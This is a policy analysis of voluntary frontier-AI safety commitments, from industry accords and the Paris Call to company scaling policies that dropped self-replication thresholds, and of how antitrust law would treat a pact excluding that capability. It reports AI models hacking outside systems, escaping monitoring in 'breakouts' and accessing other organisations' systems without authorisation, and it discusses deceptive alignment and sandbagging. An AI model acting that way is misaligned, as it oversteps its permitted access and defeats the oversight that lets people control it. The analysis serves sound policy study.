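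Commentators disagree about how much the accord achieves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is hard to answer, because two companies with very different controls could both pass an audit. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may reduce the problem.

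Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the internal safety team could make it harder for executives to dismiss such warnings again.

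The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, is the only one of the four that names loss of control. The version Government.nl published, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with loss of control among the risks. Developers also promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping any model operations "within their control", both during training and when their own staff use a model. That wording leaves out a model that has copied itself to a stranger's server, where the developer has no control. The promise would still help with a model on the company's own machines, where the agents in both of OpenAI's 2026 breakouts were running. The commitment to outside evaluation is weaker, since developers need only support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

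Reports differ on who signed the Paris Call because the organisers kept it open to new names. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries and ten companies. A day later the Dutch government listed nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither list includes xAI, so three of the five model developers in the White House accord (Google, Meta and xAI) are absent from the Paris Call. Stanciuc also notes that the call sets no shared risk limits.

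| Joint promise | Companies | Main duty | Replication or loss of control | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 | Test major new models and report on them | Replication, as a subject for testing | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Give up a model if its risk stays above the company's own threshold | Neither | None |
| White House, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Neither by name, but covers unintended hacking | None |
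| Paris, November 2026 | 10, then 9 | Be able to shut down models within the company's control | Loss of control | None |

None of these promises is a pace agreement, and none is quite a capability norm, because no company promised its rivals that it would keep a capability they had all named out of its AI systems.

### How replication disappeared from company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all listed self-replication in their first frontier safety policies as a capability that would require them to act. By the end of 2025, all three had removed or downgraded it.

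The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a threshold for early signs of self-replication. If a model succeeded half the time across a list of test tasks, Anthropic would have to apply stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous work, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further but would not automatically have to strengthen its safeguards.

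Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. None is for self-replication. The threshold for misaligned AI is the closest to evasion of oversight, because it covers systems with access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for "subterfuge" that they could plausibly sabotage important work. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

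OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of its main risk categories. A model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction would reach the highest risk level, and OpenAI would not develop it further unless safeguards reduced the risk. The second version, from April 2025, dropped this category and listed autonomous replication among its "research categories", along with undermining safeguards, sandbagging and long-range autonomy.

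As a result, the framework requires safeguards only in the three categories OpenAI still tracks: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to the passages excerpted by METR, a model that reaches the "high" threshold in one of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. For the research categories, OpenAI promised to study the danger but set no threshold that could stop a release. A model that replicated by hacking might still reach the cybersecurity threshold, but one that copied itself by opening cloud accounts might not reach any.

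Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its own aims from the people overseeing it. The version in METR's December 2025 comparison covers misalignment but does not list replication as a separate threat. Evasion of oversight became more prominent in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies and replication became less so, while both became less prominent in OpenAI's.

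The companies may have had good reasons for these changes. A replicating model is much less dangerous if it is well aligned and closely watched, so a threshold for deception might track the danger better. But all three companies made the changes in the same years that models were improving quickly at the component skills, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its replication tests. A threshold based on ordinary computer tasks would soon have applied to any good coding agent.

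The 2023 policies measured a model's ability to replicate itself partly by testing for skills that customers want. If rival companies wrote a new norm the same way, they could expect the same pressure to drop it.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

The policies of 2024 and 2025 also addressed bad behaviour by rivals. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

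A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the existing danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's less specific February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

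The companies reason that if a dangerous model is already available, a careful developer cannot remove the danger by holding back its own. It would lose customers to the less careful company, and with them some of the money and influence it could have used for safety. This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it.

Suppose companies A, B and C each offer a frontier model. With full safeguards, each model has a 1 percent chance per year of producing a copy that nobody can shut down. C then releases a model with poor safeguards and a 10 percent chance of such an escape. B uses its clause to relax its own safeguards, which raises its chance to 5 percent, still half of C's. Both of A's rivals are now less careful than A, so A does the same. Finally C restores its safeguards, perhaps after a scandal. These numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that escapes at the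 three companies are independent.

| Stage | A | B | C | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the norm | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| C breaks it | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11.8% |
| B relaxes its safeguards | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15.4% |
| A relaxes its safeguards | 5% | 5% | 10% | 18.8% |
| C restores its safeguards | 5% | 5% | 1% | 10.7% |

A and B each add about 3.5 percentage points, and each can truthfully say that C added more. Together they add about 7 points, close to C's 8.8. When C returns to the norm, A and B can each still cite the other, so neither clause requires either company to return. The risk stays at more than three times its original level, even though the company that left the norm first has returned to it. A mistaken report that C had left the norm could start the same sequence.

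OpenAI's conditions would stop this at the third row if the company applied them strictly, because B's step raises the overall risk by almost a third. But B would decide for itself whether that increase was "meaningful". The clauses might also deter C from breaking the norm, since C would know that its advantage would not last. Punishment in a repeated game deters in the same way, but here it also exposes everybody else to more danger.

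Anthropic's current policy works the other way round. Under what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, the company will aim to follow its strictest recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the example, A would start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them once it was confident that B and C were strengthening theirs. If B and C had the same clause, all three could wait indefinitely. A trusted auditor could break the deadlock by confirming to each company that the others were ready.

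### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its AI advanced faster than the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The commitment did not depend on other companies pausing too.

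On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of its policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It also introduced regular risk reports on Anthropic's models and published safety roadmaps, which set goals that the company grades itself against.

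Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred a more flexible response over binding the company in advance.

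The second reason was technical. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Two weeks before the change, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). A fixed threshold is less useful if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. That is also when the threshold is least convenient for the company, because an uncertain result could stop its most valuable project.

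Anthropic withdrew the promise in anticipation of a situation that it acknowledges "has not yet arisen", in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones go on. It did not need to remove the whole commitment to deal with that case, because version 2.0 already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this gives rivals nothing to rely on, since any company is free to do the same.

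According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the subject closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some decided that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. It is less clear whether the change also broke the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they publicly give reasons, as Anthropic did. But a promise is worth much less to rivals if the company that made it can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep.

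This episode is mainly evidence about unilateral promises to halt development. A company that paused would have given up all the commercial benefits of a new model, whereas one that promised to keep self-replication out of a released product might need only more training or better safeguards. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against voluntary agreements on the pace of development than against norms on specific capabilities, though it should make a rival cautious about relying on either.

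### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey. Five companies answered the survey. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

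Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's grades were lowest in existential safety. The reviewers gave credit for monitoring models' reasoning and for provisions on loss of control, but thought these would not keep a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

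The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts".

The institute has campaigned for years against the race to build more powerful AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have graded more generously. The method also favours companies that publish a lot. Mistral complained that it penalises open models, whose customers choose their own safety controls. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

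### What has lasted

Companies' cooperation with government testing started badly but has since improved. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's institute, AISI, this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that AISI and its American counterpart had both arranged to examine some models before release, with the American reviews covering cybersecurity and misuse. Forlini describes the White House's own vetting scheme as optional for companies, so this testing has expanded without a legal duty to take part.

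Companies have also kept publishing their policies, even when the changes were embarrassing. Anthropic's log lists nine versions of its policy and records several failures to comply with the first. One set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. Critics needed these publications to show that the pause commitments had weakened, and legislators later built on the policies when they wrote their own rules.

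At least once, a company took costly action because of a threshold it had published. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. They include filters that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and Anthropic's current policy commits it to maintaining or improving the protections. Anthropic kept its promise in substance. Just before the promise applied that month, however, the company made it slightly easier to keep by dropping from its security standard the requirement to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders.

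The Frontier Model Forum is a permanent organisation through which AI companies share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, days after promising the White House that they would establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published technical work on safety evaluations and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

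A developer whose model learned to replicate could use this channel to warn its competitors before they trained something similar. Outsiders cannot tell how often the members exchange such warnings, and a company that receives one does not have to change its plans. The public disclosures of 2026, in which three companies told customers and rivals unflattering things about themselves, are easier to assess. OpenAI disclosed its breakouts, and according to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation and Meta reported an incident of its own.

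The surviving practices require fairly little sacrifice. Testing catches faults that a company would want to fix anyway, and publishing a policy reassures customers. Giving up a finished model is a much greater sacrifice, and there is no clear public case of a frontier developer doing so because a rival might otherwise follow. Companies kept their promises longest where they had the least to gain from breaking them, as the repeated game in the previous section would predict.

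### What would change the verdict

The most persuasive evidence that voluntary norms work would be a company keeping one when doing so hurt its business. For example, a developer might find a few weeks before launch that its best model could pass a demanding test of self-replication, then tell its rivals and delay the release to fix the problem, even though those rivals were free to overtake it. One such case might only reflect an unusually cautious chief executive, but three or four at different companies, including one already behind its competitors, would be good evidence that the norm itself was influencing decisions.

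Policies could provide evidence sooner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could restore numerical thresholds for replication and keep them through two or three revisions while their models' scores approach the limit, which they did not do between 2023 and 2025. The dates of the revisions would also help show why a threshold changed. A company that loosens a threshold a year before any model comes near it may have learned something about the risk, but one that does so in the month before a launch probably has a different reason.

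The White House accord should also produce a record, if the companies or their auditors publish the findings. The auditors should sometimes report failures, because OpenAI's monitoring failed in 2026 and other companies have had incidents. A few published failures, followed by repairs the auditors confirmed, would suggest the accord was working. Several years of clean audits alongside more breakouts would suggest the auditors were checking the wrong things or did not feel free to say what they found.

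The clauses about rivals have not been publicly tested. Some developer will probably eventually release a model that its competitors consider unsafe. If those competitors keep their own safeguards for the next few releases, voluntary promises will deserve more trust. If OpenAI or another company uses such a clause, and a third company then cites that decision as a reason to relax its own safeguards, the norm will have begun to break down as in the three-company example.

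## How antitrust law judges an agreement to leave a capability out

Since 2023, AI companies have found it easy to rewrite promises they made only to the public. A promise to one another would be harder to drop, but it would also be an agreement among competitors about what to sell. American courts have viewed such agreements with suspicion since the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890.

Legal writers on AI have mostly considered agreements to pause or slow development. Anyone advising on a narrower agreement to leave out one capability has to reason from that work and from older cases about engineers, college football, electrical conduit and cars.

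### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would ban ordinary business.

A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. An informal shared understanding is enough, but similar behaviour alone is not. MLex (2026) gives the standard illustration of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a street that raise their prices to the same level at nearly the same time. They break the law only if they are colluding, since each is free to react to the other's posted prices. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), holding that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct.

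Courts will infer an agreement from parallel conduct if there is further evidence, such as private meetings or a step that makes no business sense unless rivals take it too. This test favours a capability norm over a pace agreement. A developer that stops training its best model loses customers to its rivals, so if several stopped at once, a court might well suspect an arrangement. But a developer has its own reasons not to sell a model that escapes its owner's control, including concerns about lawsuits, insurance and customers' trust, so several companies could separately decide not to sell one.

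Once the plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses how to judge it. Some kinds of agreement are per se illegal, which means courts treat them as unlawful by nature and don't consider justifications for them. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output are the usual examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants can then offer a reason why the agreement helps competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Felstead notes that courts also have an intermediate test, the "quick look", for agreements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

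The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses plus legal fees, and a court can make any one defendant pay the whole sum. Suppose ten million people each pay $20 a month for an AI assistant, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made it worth 5 percent less to them for a year. Their losses would total $120 million, so the companies would owe $360 million plus legal fees.

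Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says a lab's chief lawyer has to ask whether the company wants to spend years in court with sums like this at stake. A friendly administration in Washington offers limited protection, because state attorneys general and consumers can sue even if federal enforcers don't. Stan reported that four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI.

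### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The most difficult precedent for any safety agreement comes from the government's 1972 suit against the National Society of Professional Engineers over an ethics rule that banned competitive bidding. Under the rule, clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before they could discuss price, and an engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. The Society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public.

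In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that engineers could not justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would endanger public safety, even if the argument was true. Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods and services, and the Court counted safety among the things competition improves. The Court said that an industry that believed it was an exception should ask Congress for an exemption. It refused to create one for dangerous products because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and exempting them all would leave little of the Sherman Act.

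AI developers therefore cannot defend a pact by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous. Dario Amodei's case for coordinated pacing comes close to that argument. One of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from counting safety benefits against competitive harm at all.

A capability norm is easier to distinguish from the engineers' rule than a pace agreement is. The Court reasoned that the engineers' rule could protect the public only by keeping fees up, since "if it had no such effect, it would not serve its intended purpose". A pace agreement also works by weakening competition, because it is meant to relieve companies of the pressure to release new models. A ban on releasing self-replicating models would work just as well if the companies competed fiercely on price and everything else.

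The U.S. Supreme Court also left some room for safety rules. It noted in a footnote that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety if they did not harm competition and mainly served to protect the public or shield the seller from liability. Its example involved a maker of hair products and a wholesaler. The footnote helps AI developers only a little, because courts worry less about restrictions a manufacturer places on its own distributor than about restrictions among rivals.

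The breadth of the engineers' rule also counted against it, since it applied to simple and complicated projects alike. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the rule barred a client from consulting several engineers at once, even after giving each of them full details of the job. He would have left open whether a profession could ever justify a rule by benefits other than more competition. The Court told the Society that it could return with a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, so an AI norm that named one capability and one test would be easier to defend than a broad one.

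### Output limits and standards written by sellers

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, for restricting how many football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it judged this one under the rule of reason because teams in a league have to agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players, to have a game to sell. The association still lost, because its plan reduced the number of televised games and raised their price.

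A promise not to release a certain kind of model is, in form, a limit on output. To avoid per se treatment as the football association did, developers would have to show that their product depends on the promise. This would be difficult, since they have sold AI models for years without one. It might become easier after a serious escape, for example if insurers refused to cover any AI agent until the whole industry had adopted a rule. A better argument, which Felstead mentions, is that courts may decline to apply the per se rule to a kind of arrangement they have little experience with.

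The leading case on safety standards concerns the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. The code approved steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product too. An expert panel agreed, but the country's largest producer of steel conduit and others in the steel trade packed the 1980 annual meeting with new members whose only function was to vote the proposal down, and they succeeded.

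The steel producer claimed immunity because it was trying to influence legislation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). It said that a private standard can benefit competition only if there are safeguards against bias by members with an economic interest in restraining competition. It was not enough that the producer had followed the association's own voting rules. The jury had awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, according to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court, and trebling raised this to $11.4 million.

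Frontier developers know the most about testing for autonomous replication, but they would also gain the most from a test that smaller rivals failed. For instance, they might ignore a model's refusals when scoring it, which is technically defensible but would keep some cheap competitors off the market. A start-up that failed the test could make much the same complaint as the plastic manufacturer.

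### Car makers who agreed to stay dirty

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment to control exhaust fumes. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the government had encouraged the companies to work together on the problem, but it now said they had used their cooperation to hinder progress as far back as 1953.

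The companies settled in October 1969 by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A later version of the decree, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, covered designs and methods as well as devices.

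No court ever ruled that the companies had broken the law, and they admitted nothing. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed follow-on suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The plaintiffs had conceded earlier that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, the trial court noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The case is therefore better evidence of what enforcers will challenge than of what courts will find illegal. Because the car makers had official encouragement, as AI developers do, the case should also make AI developers cautious about the regular meetings on common standards that they promised in the White House accord.

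In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three had technology that cleaned the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At technical meetings over more than five years, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission treated the restriction of technical development as an infringement in itself, although the companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers. It accepted some of their other cooperation, such as joint work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

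### Suppressing a hazard instead of a benefit

Supporters of a norm against autonomous replication would say that the comparison with the car makers helps them. The car makers held back exhaust-cleaning technology that would have made the air cleaner, so competition over it could have protected the public. The norm would hold back a dangerous capability, and it is hard to see how the public would gain if developers competed over which model is best at escaping.

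The difference does not settle the case, because companies that restrain competition often call what they are suppressing a hazard, as the engineers did with low bids. Another of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts warned of a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. A judge who applied the per se rule would not consider whether the hazard was real.

A more useful distinction is between agreeing on a minimum and agreeing on a maximum. The German companies agreed on a maximum, since none of them would clean exhaust much better than the others. A promise not to release a self-replicating model sets a minimum, which any company can exceed, for example by using stronger monitoring or by also withholding less capable models. But developers could easily turn the minimum into a maximum. If they agreed that passing the shared test was enough and that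 nobody would advertise better results, they would have stopped competing on safety. In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 car makers and their trade association about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of old cars, which included an agreement not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. Developers would probably run less legal risk by agreeing not to advertise a model's ability to escape than by agreeing not to advertise its controls.

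The best argument for the norm is that it takes away nothing customers want. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the federal agencies' 2026 inquiry into collaboration among competitors that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to make consumers worse off, not whether competitors formally coordinate. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Competitor Collaboration in the AI Era* similarly argues that collaboration on safety usually promotes competition, and that the law should target agreements that suppress rivalry.

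For this norm, the argument is persuasive only if the definition is narrow. Claude Opus 4.6 usually passed Palisade Research's test against weakly defended machines, so a norm that set its threshold there would have kept a successful product off the market, and a plaintiff could call that product's customers as witnesses. A threshold based on well-defended targets and long survival would remove less of what people pay for. The companies could support their case with sales data showing that customers don't mind an agent that asks permission first.

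None of this rescues a pace agreement, which would delay models that customers plainly want.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, gives the most detailed plan for halting work on AI models that show dangerous capabilities. Felstead sets out its five steps. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and does not publish related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. The developers then analyse the capability and take precautions, and they resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

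A dangerous capability triggers coordinated pausing, as under a capability norm, but the result is closer to a temporary pace agreement for one class of models. Suppose company A's model learns to replicate itself. Only A would hold back its model under a simple release norm, but under coordinated pausing companies B and C would also stop work on comparable models, even if theirs had passed every test.

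Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, which raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. In the second, developers contract with each other to pause, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn the contract per se as a limit on output. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one developer's failed audit would still stop another from selling. In the fourth, a law requires the pause, and companies that obey it do not break antitrust law.

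### One norm under four designs

The legal risk of a simpler norm also depends on its design. Suppose the rule is that no company releases a model that can replicate autonomously, meaning that the model, with its own safeguards in place, can spread to well-defended machines and survive there. Frontier developers could adopt this rule in at least four ways.

| Design | Agreement between rivals? | Likely test | Legal risk | How far rivals can rely on it |
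|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Not without further evidence | None if there is no agreement | Low | Little |
| Independent standard | Possibly, if sellers control it or agree to obey it | Usually rule of reason | Low to moderate | Somewhat |
| Contracts with a shared auditor | Arguable | Probably rule of reason | Moderate | A good deal |
| Signed mutual pledge | Yes | Disputed | Highest | Most, if it has penalties |

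With separate policies, each company announces the rule for itself. In the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that antitrust law does not cover an individual seller's decision to hold back. The legal risk comes from what companies say to each other. If one developer announces that it will adopt the rule when its rivals do, and they reply that they accept, a plaintiff will call this an offer and an acceptance. Such a plaintiff could already quote Anthropic's current policy, which ties its strictest recommendations to what competitors do. A company would be safer giving a reason that holds whatever its rivals decide, such as its own liability for a model that escapes.

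OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. That consent could turn OpenAI's own decision into an agreement between rivals.

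Under an independent standard, an outside body writes and publishes the test, and customers or insurers may ask for it. *Allied Tube* shows what the body would need, including voting rules that prevent any group of sellers from taking control, published reasons and a way for developers to appeal. The companies should also avoid agreeing among themselves to sell only models that pass, because that would be a mutual pledge even though an outside body wrote the test.

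*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that the rule might also come from a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association, which could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. To qualify for rule-of-reason treatment, the rule would have to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge an engineer's work, without directly affecting prices or output. The paper presents this only as a plausible argument. A ban on release directly affects output, so the argument would fit a rule about how engineers train and test models better than one about what their employers sell.

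With a shared auditor, the simple norm has an advantage over coordinated pausing, because each company's contract can cover only its own models. The auditor tests company A's model and tells A whether it may release it, and company B is unaffected. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels that used the same pricing software. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* explains that no confidential information was pooled and that the hotels did not have to follow the software's recommendations. The shared auditor would see confidential information, and the companies would have to follow its findings. The auditor could make the arrangement less like a cartel by never passing one client's information to another and by publishing only a pass or a fail.

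The contracts should also take effect whether or not competitors sign. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), two cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same demand in a letter that named all eight. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed with one another, because each knew the plan depended on the others. An auditor who waited for every frontier developer to sign before starting work would create similar evidence.

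A signed mutual pledge is clearly an agreement, so the outcome depends on how the court judges it. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that an agreement among competitors to refuse to make certain products is usually illegal per se. The developers would reply that courts have no experience with this kind of promise and that developers still compete on every feature customers pay for. They would have a fair chance of getting a full hearing under the rule of reason, and of winning if the pledge defined the excluded capability narrowly. But few company lawyers would want their company to be the first to test this in court, because a contract with an auditor offers much of the benefit at less risk.

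### Whether an effective pact proves the case against it

Felstead argues that whatever makes a pause effective also helps a plaintiff. Companies need to commit themselves, notify each other of failures, verify compliance and punish defection, and each of these is evidence of an agreement and its terms. The engineers' case supports him. The Society claimed it had never enforced its ban on bidding, but the trial court found that it had actively policed its members, and that finding counted against the Society.

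He is right about a signed pledge, but companies could obtain some of the same benefits without dealing with each other. A developer can commit itself in contracts with its own customers. It can report an incident to the public, which also informs its rivals. An auditor can verify compliance, and customers or insurers can punish a breach by leaving. Companies that relied on these methods would give up direct retaliation, the threat that makes them keep their promises in the repeated game. A company that sees a rival sell a self-replicating model can still reconsider its own policy without having agreed beforehand to do so.

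In a rule-of-reason case, the plaintiff must prove that an agreement exists and then that it unreasonably restrains competition. Competitors often make lawful agreements, and Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive. At the second stage, a precise definition and an outside auditor would help the defendants by showing that the pact covered one hazard and did not hide a wider agreement. A vague private understanding might be harder to prove, but it would be much harder to defend once it came out. Felstead's point is strongest against a pause, where the plaintiff may need to prove only the agreement.

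### Europe and Britain

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under European Union law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it can apply to any foreign company active in the EU. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns.

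Article 101 differs from American law mainly in containing its own exception. An agreement can stand if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it must and leaves real competition in the market. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers stop producing and importing their least efficient models. Customers lost some cheap machines, but the Commission counted lower electricity bills and reduced pollution as benefits. This is probably the closest precedent anywhere for an agreement to leave out something harmful, though energy use is easier to measure than the chance that an AI system will escape.

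Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally lawful if all competitors can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. An independent replication test could meet these conditions, but a binding pledge could not, because its signatories would have to comply. They would need to rely on the exception instead. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority follows much the same approach to standards. It published more generous guidance for environmental agreements in 2023, but that guidance would not cover an AI pledge.

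### What a court would have to decide

If a customer or a smaller developer challenged the pledge in the United States, the judge would first have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, and that choice might decide the case. A judge who saw the pledge as an agreement to limit output would apply the per se rule and find it illegal without considering the companies' reasons, while one who saw it as an unfamiliar safety rule would apply the rule of reason and let the companies explain it.

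Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff would have to define a market and show that the pledge harmed competition in it. Losing a few dangerous models might have little effect if the market were all frontier models, but the pledge could have a large effect if the market were AI agents that run servers without supervision, especially on a small company that sold nothing else. Expert witnesses would argue over whether the test separated dangerous replication from routine server work, a question researchers have not yet settled.

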